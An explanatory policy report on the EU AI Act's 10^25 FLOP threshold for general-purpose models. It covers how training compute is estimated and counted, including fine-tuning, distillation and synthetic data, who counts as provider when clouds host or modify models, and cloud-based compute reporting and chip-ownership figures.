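The Act's rules on general-purpose AI models apply to a model's provider, which is usually its developer. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Most must also document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it.

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. Systemic risk is specific to the most capable models and could spread widely through the products built on them. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks. The threshold is a tenth of the one in the three US state laws, so a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train exceeds only the European threshold.

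The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies these rules. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It generally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate language or turn text into images or video.

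A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Providers allocate chips well before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the run begins. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep counting compute even after release, because the Commission treats the provider's later updates as part of the same model.

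A provider can argue that its model is less capable than expected for its training compute, but the extra duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. Promising safeguards doesn't strengthen the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to these duties, using criteria that include its number of users.

The threshold appears to be unchanged in 2026. An amending regulation that took effect in July extended the deadlines for other parts of the Act but not for the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to both April and July 2026, but the rules it describes match the text that the Commission released on July 18, 2025, the date given in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine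 providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The threshold may change. About 20 models were above it at the end of 2024 (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*), and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's research centre, recommends using the threshold to pick out only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), Erben, Negele and colleagues would raise it to 10^26. The Commission can change the number without a new law.

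### Two ways to estimate the total

The European Commission accepts any reasonable method and describes two. A developer can start from its hardware:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Here *C* is the training compute, *N* is the number of chips, *L* is the number of seconds they ran, *H* is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and *U* is the average share of that peak the chips achieved. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips for 26 days, or about 2.25 million seconds. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and averages 40% of that peak, the total is about 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

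The developer can also start from the model itself:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*P* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 comes from the operations each parameter takes part in for each token, roughly two when the model processes the token and four more when the training software works out how to adjust that parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, which is also 9 × 10^24 operations.

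The two methods won't always agree this well. The formula based on parameters suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so using the full count would overestimate their compute. The hardware formula can also give too high an estimate, because chips often repeat a calculation to avoid storing its result, and the Commission lets developers leave out that repetition.

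A developer that trains on several clouds has to add up its chips and hours across all of them, and no single cloud provider can check the total. Ansari notes that the EU relies on developers' own figures and has no independent technical way to verify them.

The estimate has to be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, so a compliant estimate can be below the threshold when the model's actual compute is above it. This can happen with any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24. Under the guidelines, a developer in that position should monitor its compute closely, but it doesn't have to notify the Commission just because the margin of error extends past the threshold.

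### Which steps count

Under the Commission's general rule, providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes the original training run, fine-tuning, and generating synthetic data (training material written by a model).

Suppose the developer with the 9 × 10^24 FLOP run also used 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private synthetic data. Its total is 1.1 × 10^25, so it must notify the Commission. The Commission counts rejected samples too, because the developer had to generate them to find the good ones. If the developer kept only a tenth of the samples and counted only those, its total would be 9.2 × 10^24, below the threshold.

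The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, an earlier set of recommendations from 2024, covers fewer steps than the Commission does. The Forum is an association of large AI developers, so its members must follow whatever rule regulators adopt.

| Compute | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Low-precision operations | Count the same as others | Count the same as others |
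| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including rejected samples | Not addressed |
| Generating public synthetic data | Need not count | Not addressed |
| Abandoned experiments and versions | Need not count if only people learned from them | Should not count |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Need not count | Should not count |
| Training models that are later merged | Counts | Counts if the merged model gets further training |
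| Training a teacher model for distillation | Need not count | Not addressed |
| Tests of the finished model | Need not count | Not addressed |
| Permitted error | 30% of the estimate | Approximations that change the total by less than 5% |

The Forum's 5% error limit applies to small operations that a developer knowingly leaves out of a formula, while the Commission's 30% limit covers any error in the estimate, including errors in a forecast made before training starts.

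Erben and colleagues would instead count by default any computation that directly adjusts the parameters of a released model, and allow exclusions only under clear criteria. The Commission's rule reaches further because it also counts the generation of synthetic data, which doesn't itself adjust any parameters. A default like theirs helps when developers invent a new training technique, which a fixed list of steps would miss until someone updated it.

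### Discarded runs, open resources and safety work

Suppose a developer trains five versions of a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP each and releases the best. It has used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but both the Commission and the Forum would normally count only 3 × 10^24. That seems right if the aim is to predict capability, since the released model is probably only somewhat better than average for its size. Counting all five would make cheating harder, because a developer could no longer leave out useful work by describing it as a failed experiment, a claim that outsiders would struggle to disprove.

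The Commission's rule closes the most obvious version of this loophole by counting the compute from an abandoned run if the developer uses its weights as the starting point for the final model. The compute doesn't count if the developer's staff only learned from the run how to train more efficiently. The Forum says developers should leave out discarded branches because information from them isn't explicitly included in the final model.

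The European Commission excludes the compute used to generate public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. This is fair to a developer that collects text from the web without knowing which pages a model wrote, but the exclusion also seems to cover a developer that generated the data itself. If the developer in the earlier example published its synthetic data, its total would apparently drop from 1.1 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^24 without any change to the model. Publishing the data would help competitors, so few developers are likely to do it just to avoid notifying the Commission.

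The Commission treats open weights differently from open data. A developer that starts from somebody else's published weights has to include the compute that produced them. It makes no difference who paid for that compute, because the rule is about capability. A rule meant to identify rich companies might leave out compute the developer didn't pay for.

A developer at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP that uses another 2 × 10^23 to train its model to refuse dangerous requests will cross the threshold, and might skip some of that training to avoid the extra duties. Exempting safety training would remove this incentive. However, much of the same training also teaches a model to follow instructions, so developers could label a lot of ordinary work as safety.

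As a compromise, the Commission excludes evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, from training compute, but counts any training that changes the model. This seems sensible, because testing doesn't make the model more capable and is the work regulators would least want to discourage. The Forum's rule about combined systems also helps, because it treats a separately trained safety filter as a separate model.

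### When a company modifies another company's model

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model doesn't usually become a provider. The European Commission considers the company a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the company's own training compute must exceed a third of the compute used to train the original model.

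Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a third of that is 10^25. A company that modifies the model becomes a provider under this test if it uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but not if it uses 6 × 10^24. Because the original model was above the systemic-risk threshold, the law presumes that the modified one is too, and the new provider has to notify the Commission and assess the risks.

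Developers often keep their training compute secret. If the modifying company doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the limit at a third of the relevant legal threshold instead of a third of the original's compute. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the company that used 6 × 10^24 would become a provider after all. For other general-purpose models, it is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. If the original is above the relevant threshold, the substitute limit is never higher than the one based on its actual compute, so a company has good reason to find out the real number.

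The one-third test can leave a model above 10^25 FLOP without anyone responsible for its systemic risks. Suppose the original model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2.5 × 10^24, for a total of 1.05 × 10^25. The second company isn't a provider because it added less than a third of the original compute, and the original developer's own model is still below the threshold. This can happen whenever the original took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Several companies could also modify a model in turn, each using less than a third of the original compute. The Commission describes the test as indicative, so it could still decide that a smaller change was significant.

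Pistillo and Villalobos give some reason to think that a third is too high. In the evidence they reviewed, fine-tuning produced a statistically significant improvement of about 2% once it used 14.4% of the original training compute. They recommended that the United States count fine-tuning toward its own threshold, since repealed, when it used more than 15% of the original compute. But a 2% improvement may not be a significant change for the Commission's purposes. A bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 had a limit closer to the Commission's. It would have covered fine-tuning above 3 × 10^25 FLOP for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, if the fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million.

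Compute is also a poor measure of the risk from some of the most worrying modifications. A company can remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it with a tiny fraction of the original compute, which may increase the risk considerably.

It isn't always clear who has modified the model. A bank that fine-tunes a model through a cloud chooses the training data but may never hold the resulting weights. The Commission says control of the weights may be an important factor, which suggests that a customer who doesn't control them might not count as the modifier. In practice, few banks will use close to a third of the compute that went into a frontier model.

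### Whether a cloud is the provider

The Act defines a provider as a company that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed for it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there commercially for the first time, whether for payment or for free. Offering it through a cloud is one way to do this.

| What the cloud does | Provider of the model |
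|---|---|
| Rents chips to a developer | Developer |
| Hosts a developer's model for customers | Developer |
| Licenses an existing model and sells it under the cloud's own brand | Probably the developer |
| Has a model developed for it and sells it under its own name | Cloud |
| Modifies a model, using more than a third of its original compute | Cloud, for the modified model |
| Puts a model into a product for the EU after the developer clearly ruled out use there | Cloud |

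The closest example to hosting in the European Commission's list is a developer that uploads its model to another company's online repository, in which case the developer is the provider. By the same reasoning, Anthropic is the provider of Claude on Amazon Bedrock, even though AWS runs the model.

OpenAI is likewise the provider of its models on Azure under the Act, because it developed them and supplied them to Microsoft. OpenAI reportedly regards Microsoft as the principal for accounting purposes, but the Act does not use the accounting test. The company that books most of the revenue can therefore have none of the Act's duties for the model.

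A cloud that sells a developer's model under its own name is probably not the provider, though this case is less certain. To be the provider, the cloud would also have to develop the model or have it developed, and licensing a finished model is neither. The Commission also says that a developer becomes the provider when it first supplies its model to another company in the EU. The Act is stricter about high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Mayer Brown explains that a distributor of these systems can take on the provider's obligations, for example by putting its own name on the system. The Commission's guidelines contain no similar rule for models.

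The simplest case is a cloud that rents out chips. If a developer trains a model on 10,000 rented chips, all of the compute counts toward the developer's model and none toward the cloud. If the compute counted toward the cloud, the largest clouds would cross the threshold on the combined total of thousands of customers' unrelated projects, and that total would not show how capable any one model was.

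A cloud company that builds someone else's model into a chatbot may still have duties of its own as the provider of the chatbot, even though the developer remains the provider of the model.

### Getting more capability from less training compute

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that the original training run accounted for 90–99% of a model's training compute when lawmakers drafted the Act. Developers now get more of their improvements from other methods. Pistillo and Villalobos examined how four of these methods could keep a capable model below a threshold. They wrote before the Commission's final guidelines, which address some of their concerns.

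The guidelines largely close the fine-tuning loophole for a developer that fine-tunes its own model. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^24, the total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos were mainly worried about the US rule at the time, which didn't make clear whether fine-tuning counted.

Model expansion means adding parameters to a trained model and continuing to train it. The Commission counts both stages of training, because it includes the compute used to produce the weights that the developer started with. Expansion can still take less compute than training a large model from scratch, and Pistillo and Villalobos estimate the saving at 20–76%. If that saving applies to the whole total, an expanded model that counts as 9 × 10^24 FLOP could perform like one that took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 3.8 × 10^25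 FLOP to train from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators adjust for the saving, but the range is so wide that the choice of adjustment would often determine whether a model crosses a compute threshold.

A developer can also use more compute at inference, letting the model do more calculation before it answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute for each answer can replace about 99% of the training compute. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train might then match one that took 10^26. The Commission counts compute spent on training a model to reason, but not compute later used to answer customers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that counting this later compute would stretch the Act's wording quite far.

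When a cloud hosts a model, the customer or the maker of an application often chooses how much reasoning it does. The same model could therefore perform well below the frontier for one customer and close to it for another, and the developer may not be able to see which. A single number fixed at the end of training doesn't reflect these differences, so regulators would need to test the model at the highest settings that customers can use.

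The remaining loophole is model reuse, which includes distilling a large "teacher" model into a smaller "student". Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten, and recommend accounting for this when applying the threshold.

### Counting a teacher model's compute twice

When a teacher model generates private training data for a student model, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate the data toward the student's total, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose a teacher took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and uses another 10^24 to generate one private dataset, and the developer then trains two students on that data with 4 × 10^24 each. Each student's total is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the 10^25 threshold, although both may have learned much of what the teacher can do.

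If the developer sells the teacher model in the EU, it has to assess the teacher's risks anyway. The gap is bigger when the developer keeps the teacher for itself and sells only the student models. The Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product. A regulator might argue that training the students is such a process, but the guidelines don't mention this case.

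One remedy would be to count the teacher's training toward each student as well as toward the teacher.

| | With the teacher's training included | Commission's rule | Each operation counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Shared dataset | Included in both students | Included in both students | 0.1 × 10^25 |
| First student | 3.5 × 10^25 | 0.5 × 10^25 | 0.4 × 10^25 |
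| Second student | 3.5 × 10^25 | 0.5 × 10^25 | 0.4 × 10^25 |
| Sum | 10 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^25 |

With the teacher included, all three models are above the threshold. The teacher's 3 × 10^25 FLOP rightly appears three times in the column, because a regulator assesses each model separately by how much computation its abilities might depend on. Training another student doesn't reduce that amount for the first. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use compute to find models that deserve a closer look, and then rely on evaluations to decide what precautions those models need. Counting the teacher more than once does little harm in a first filter like that.

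There are good reasons not to count the teacher's training compute in full every time. A small company might train its model on a few thousand purchased answers from a much larger model. Adding all of the larger model's training compute would put the small company above the threshold, even though its model learned very little from the teacher. A company that buys the answers through a cloud may also have no way of knowing how much compute the teacher took. Multiplying the student's own compute by a fixed factor, in line with Pistillo and Villalobos's estimate, removes the need to know the teacher's compute. With a factor of ten, each student in the example would count as 5 × 10^25, more than the teacher itself, so ten is probably too high as a general rule.

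An estimate of the industry's training compute has to count each operation once. The chips in the example performed 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, so the sum of 10 × 10^25 would overstate the total by a factor of about 2.5. Even the Commission's rule gives a slightly high sum, because the shared dataset counts toward both students.

For the same reason, the sum of the figures that providers send to the Commission would not be the total training compute for Europe or the world. It would count some operations under more than one model. It would also leave out abandoned runs, tests and repeated calculations, although these used chip time, and every model that stayed below 10^25 FLOP and was not designated.

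## Compute reported by cloud providers and by their tenants

The European Commission relies on developers to report their own training compute. A cloud provider that rents chips to a developer (its tenant) could report a second figure for the same work, and in 2023 and 2024 the US government planned to collect compute data from both providers and developers. Most of that plan never took effect, but researchers are still proposing versions of it. The provider's figure is useful for checking the tenant's, but adding the two figures counts the same work twice.

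### The US reporting plans

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required developers to tell the federal government about any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. It also required companies with a large computing cluster to disclose the cluster's location and computing power. According to Ansari, a cluster counted if it could perform more than 10^20 operations a second and its network carried more than 100 gigabits a second. About 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips have a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second. If they averaged 40% of that peak, they would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days.

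When a laboratory trained a model on a cloud's cluster, the laboratory would report operations, which measure work done, and the cloud would report operations per second, which measure capacity. Adding the two figures would make no sense.

The Commerce Department proposed two rules in 2024 to put the order into practice:

- **Foreign customers (January).** Clouds would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The rule also covered foreign resellers of American cloud services, so a customer could not stay anonymous by buying through an intermediary.
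- **Quarterly reports (September).** US companies would have to report every quarter if they had trained a model above 10^26 operations or acquired a large cluster, or planned to within six months. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, would collect the answers.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had finalised either rule, and neither appears to have taken effect since. The rule on foreign customers would be easier to revive, because it was also based on an order from Trump's first term.

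Ansari argues that Biden's order showed that reporting by cloud providers is feasible. That seems generous, because no provider ever filed regular reports under either rule. Ansari acknowledges that nobody has tested how accurate or complete the reports would be if companies tried to mislead the government.

As of July 2026, US export rules did not directly regulate access to chips through a cloud, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). BIS can attach conditions on cloud use when it licenses a chip export. Americans may also need a licence to help train a model if they know it will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for organisations based in certain countries under a US arms embargo. Foreign data centres with a special authorisation to receive chips must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but an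 inventory does not show how each customer used the chips.

Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of advanced chips when national security or foreign policy is at stake. No current federal rule appears to require cloud providers to routinely report how much compute each customer uses.

### Why regulators would ask clouds

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for having cloud providers do the reporting. It argues that providers can secure the models on their machines, keep records for governments, verify what customers claim and cut off customers who break the rules. They suit these roles because large training runs need more chips than most companies own, and because providers already keep much of the necessary information.

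Ansari says those records include the type and number of chips a customer used, for how long, how the chips were connected, and how much power and network bandwidth they consumed. Cloud providers collect this information for billing and fraud detection, and can do so without reading a customer's data or code.

The records can also indicate what kind of work the chips did. Ansari reports that software trained on such signals identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The distinction matters because a threshold for training compute should not count compute used to answer users' questions. But the customers in those tests were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who disguise their training as other work. Accuracy also falls when training is spread across several clouds.

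### Provisioning audits

Avellar and Grunewald propose a more specific scheme, which they call compute provisioning audits. The audits would check whether a foreign cloud had stayed within a limit on the number of operations it supplies to customers outside the United States. No such limit exists yet, but BIS might impose one as a condition of buying American chips.

The cloud provider would collect its records of which machines it allocated to each customer, along with bills and usage data. It would estimate the operations in each job with the hardware formula that the European Commission accepts from developers. It would then add up each customer's jobs and compare the result with the chip-hours on the customer's bills. Twice a year, the provider would send the totals and supporting records to BIS or to an accredited auditor, though BIS has no system for accrediting auditors yet.

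The share of peak speed that the chips achieve is probably the least reliable number in the calculation. If the cloud can't measure it, Avellar and Grunewald would let the cloud assume a standard value or estimate the work from electricity use. A cloud that assumed 40% for a customer that achieved 25% would overstate that customer's compute by 60%. The error would be largest for customers that leave rented chips partly idle.

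Two reports a year might also be too few for anyone to intervene in time. A cluster at the old order's threshold could pass 10^26 operations in a month, and its tenant could release the model before the cloud provider's next report was due.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits as moderately effective but say a sophisticated customer could get around them. To limit the burden, they suggest auditing only heavy users in countries with a high risk of prohibited use. They also point out that some of the most worrying projects, such as weapons development, may not need an exceptional amount of compute, in which case audits of heavy users would miss them.

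A customer could also stay below the limit by splitting its work among several clouds. Avellar and Grunewald therefore say clouds would probably need a shared information platform, similar to the arrangements banks use to spot fraud across institutions.

### One model trained on three clouds

Suppose a developer trains a model in three stages, each on a different cloud and each using 4 × 10^25 operations, and every company reports accurately.

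| Reporter | Operations reported | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| First cloud | 4 × 10^25 | No |
| Second cloud | 4 × 10^25 | No |
| Third cloud | 4 × 10^25 | No |
| Developer | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Sum of the four reports | 2.4 × 10^26 | Yes, but twice the true total |

If only clouds had to report, and only above 10^26 operations, the regulator would not learn about a model whose training was split among clouds that each stayed below that threshold. Executive Order 14110 avoided this by making the developer responsible for reporting its own total. Splitting the training would still have weakened any check on the developer, because each cloud would have had records only of a customer well below the threshold.

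A regulator that received every cloud's figures, however small, could add them up to get 1.2 × 10^26, but only if it knew that the three customers were the same company. A developer might rent from one cloud in its own name, from another through a subsidiary and from the third through a reseller. Matching the accounts therefore depends on the kind of ownership information that the January 2024 proposal would have collected from foreign customers.

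The clouds' figures can also overlap with each other. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Microsoft rents some machines from smaller specialist clouds and rents them on to its own customers. If the third cloud in the example did this, its supplier would also record 4 × 10^25 operations, with the third cloud as the customer. The clouds' reports would then add up to 1.6 × 10^26, and adding the developer's report would bring the total to 2.8 × 10^26. To avoid this, the regulator could count only the cloud that deals directly with the developer.

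The developer's total and the clouds' combined total can differ even when both are correct. Of the 1.2 × 10^26 operations the clouds supplied, the developer might have used 3 × 10^25 for abandoned experiments and for answering customers. It would then correctly report training compute of 9 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. A regulator that treated everything the clouds supplied as training would wrongly accuse the developer of hiding a model. The gap is a reason to ask the developer how it used the remaining operations.

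### Privacy, trade secrets and private data centres

A cloud can count chip-hours without reading anything the customer stores. This is the best reply to customers who may object to a cloud reporting on them to a government. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which the cloud tracks each customer's chip-hours and issues warnings as the total approaches a legal threshold, which most customers would never come close to reaching. This reply is weaker for identity checks, which can require the names of a company's owners and senior staff.

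Trade secrets are a harder problem, because the amount of compute a developer uses, and when, can reveal how large its next model will be. Each cloud provider already knows what its tenants use on its own servers, but a shared platform could also show it what a rival uses on other clouds. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes its cloud providers as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", so Google, for example, would presumably want to know how much compute Anthropic uses at Amazon.

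Cloud providers could avoid this by sending their figures to a regulator or auditor that adds them up and keeps the total confidential. The US government already handles export records this way. Avellar and Grunewald note that several agencies can use the records for enforcement but do not publish them, partly for commercial reasons. Someone could still leak or steal the data, and that would do more damage if it were all in one place.

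Neither arrangement covers a developer that trains in its own data centres, because no cloud provider is involved to report on it. Executive Order 14110 partly addressed this by requiring owners of computing clusters to report them, whether or not they rented them out. Those reports would show that a company could train a large model, but not whether it had. Electricity use can also reveal large data centres, but Ansari points out that it doesn't by itself distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

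The gap may grow even for developers that now depend on clouds. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, citing Fortune, reports that under a strategy called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic will lease the computing equipment while other companies supply the buildings and electricity and run the data centres. A law that placed duties only on clouds might not cover landlords or equipment suppliers, which might not keep the usage records that clouds do.

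### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Rankings of companies by compute have the same problem, because a rented chip can count for its owner or its tenant. Epoch AI publishes both kinds of ranking. *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud, while *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) credits them to the developer using them. Both measure capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could perform as many 8-bit operations per second. The table gives central estimates for the end of 2025, with 90% ranges in brackets.

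| Company | Owned | Used by its AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million (4.3–5.9) | 1.6 million (1.0–2.6) |
| Meta | 2.3 million (1.9–2.8) | 1.0 million (0.6–1.6) |
| OpenAI | Almost none | 1.7 million (1.3–2.2) |
| Anthropic | Almost none | 1.2 million (0.8–1.7) |

Google owns far more compute than the other three laboratories, while OpenAI has the highest central estimate for compute used. The ranges for use overlap so much that the order of the four is uncertain. But a list of owners would leave out OpenAI and Anthropic almost entirely, although both have as much compute to work with as laboratories inside much larger companies.

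Google's laboratory, Google DeepMind, has far less compute than Google owns, for several reasons. Epoch AI estimates that about 30% of Google's chips were not yet running. Around half of the company's AI computing served Google Cloud, whose tenants include Anthropic, and Google also needs chips for products such as search and advertising. Adding Google's 5.0 million to Anthropic's 1.2 million would double-count the chips that Anthropic rents from Google.

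The five largest owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) had 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The four laboratories in the table used about 5.5 million H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of the roughly 20 million worldwide that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports. The list of owners is therefore more useful for identifying who could supply compute, and the list of users for identifying who is training frontier models.

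Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates their compute from electrical power and spending. Its estimate for Anthropic depends heavily on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. OpenAI is a competitor, and Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference between the capacity and spending ratios, but the memo could also be wrong.

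Epoch AI also has to decide whom to count as the user of the chips when a cloud runs a developer's model for customers. It follows each company's accounting, so it includes this compute for Anthropic but tries to leave it out for OpenAI. It estimates that Microsoft's machines for running OpenAI's models could add up to 25% to OpenAI's total, which would raise it to about 2.2 million.

Epoch AI estimates that cloud sales account for about 10% of Anthropic's compute, assuming that clouds brought in 20–25% of Anthropic's revenue from running models in 2025. The prospectus later put clouds' share of Anthropic's revenue at 47%, so their share of its compute is more likely a fifth. On the published figures, Anthropic has 68% as much compute as OpenAI. It would have about 55% as much if both companies' totals included the cloud-run machines, or if both left them out, using Epoch AI's highest estimate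 for Microsoft.

Epoch AI adds that OpenAI has received no share of Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models since the two companies renegotiated their contract in April 2026. The 20% share that Futurum Group describes would then apply only to earlier sales. If so, Azure customers' use of OpenAI's models no longer adds to OpenAI's revenue, so revenue-based measures of OpenAI's size exclude it.

### Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1

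In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent more than 300 megawatts of computing power at Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Verdict reports. SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, owns the data centre. The lease moves the capacity from SpaceX's own laboratory to Anthropic in a ranking of users, but doesn't change SpaceX's position in a ranking of owners. If the 300 megawatts is the power available to the computing equipment, it equals about 200,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents at Epoch AI's conversion rates for Nvidia chips, or around a fifth of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

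Anthropic later extended the arrangement to a second site, Colossus II. In a May filing quoted by Willison, SpaceX said it was training its own Grok 5 model there while also giving Anthropic access. The cluster's total capacity would therefore not show how much either developer could use.

### Training, customers and internal use

Anthropic's prospectus shows roughly how a large tenant uses its compute. In the first half of 2026 the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware). Serving paying customers cost at most $2.38 billion, or 27%. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or about two-thirds, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

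A year earlier, paying customers accounted for up to 44% of the spending. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold over that year, so its sales would have been a very misleading guide to how it divided its compute.

These are shares of spending, and they would match shares of operations only if every operation cost the same. Anthropic runs its machines as a single pool and does not disclose how it decides the split. OpenAI appears to have divided its compute spending more evenly. Epoch AI estimates that half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 went to research and development, equivalent to about 900,000 H100s.

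Neither estimate separates training from a developer's internal use of finished models, so outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic or OpenAI uses its own models internally, although state laws require large developers to assess the risks of that use. A cloud could measure a developer's total compute but would struggle to separate out internal use, because answering an employee's question looks much the same from the outside as answering a customer's.

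### One contract in two companies' accounts

Contracts for future capacity can also appear twice. Anthropic has promised to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion for computing capacity, whether or not it uses it. Anthropic's filings list this as an obligation, and the clouds can include the same contracts in their backlogs of contracted sales. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) describes the commitments as a firm minimum for those backlogs, although Anthropic pays only as the clouds deliver the capacity. Adding Amazon's backlog entry to Anthropic's obligation would count their $110 billion contract as $220 billion.

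The table shows Anthropic's largest published commitments. The Google figure comes from the November 2 amendment to the prospectus, which raised it from $114.5 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The other figures come from the October version.

| Supplier | Amount | Ends | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
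| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | Only for a serious breach or undelivered capacity |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | About $161.2 billion | Five years from delivery | Only on default |

Google's contract is slightly larger than SpaceX's, but SpaceX's would cost about $37 billion a year at full capacity, compared with an average of about $17 billion for Google's. The SpaceX contract is also much less certain. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) valued the original agreement by assuming that payments would continue until May 2029, although either company could end it with 90 days' notice. At the current full rate of $3.1 billion a month, that notice period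 guarantees SpaceX only about $9 billion. Under US accounting rules, a host would normally leave the rest out of its backlog, so SpaceX and Anthropic could give very different figures for the same contract.

The Broadcom leases are hard to place in a ranking of owners. Broadcom supplies Google-designed chips for Anthropic to lease, without a conventional cloud in between. Epoch AI assigns ownership informally, by who controls the compute, so these chips might count as Anthropic's even though it doesn't legally own them.

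The amendment of November 10 listed $900.9 billion in total commitments by Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Most of this is for computing. Only $70.7 billion is due in the year after September 2026, and about half is due after 2030. National Law Review notes that the previous amendment's total left out another $150–175 billion of expected payments under contracts with no fixed amount.

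Counting only long-term contracts can also miss compute that a developer is already using. Rijo reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, more than half of its total compute spending in the previous six months. A regulator that tracked only multi-year contracts would have missed that capacity while counting data centres not yet built.

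## Users, misuse and incidents when a cloud serves the model

A cloud that runs a developer's model knows who the customers are and may be the only company that can read what they ask. Yet the developer publishes most of the figures on users and misuse and has most of the duties to report incidents. Two EU laws also use some user counts to help decide which models and services need closer supervision.

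### Ten thousand business users

The European Commission can decide that a model poses systemic risk even if it took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. One of the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach. The Act presumes this impact once the model has been "made available to at least 10 000 registered business users" in the EU. The number of registered end users is a separate criterion, with no threshold.
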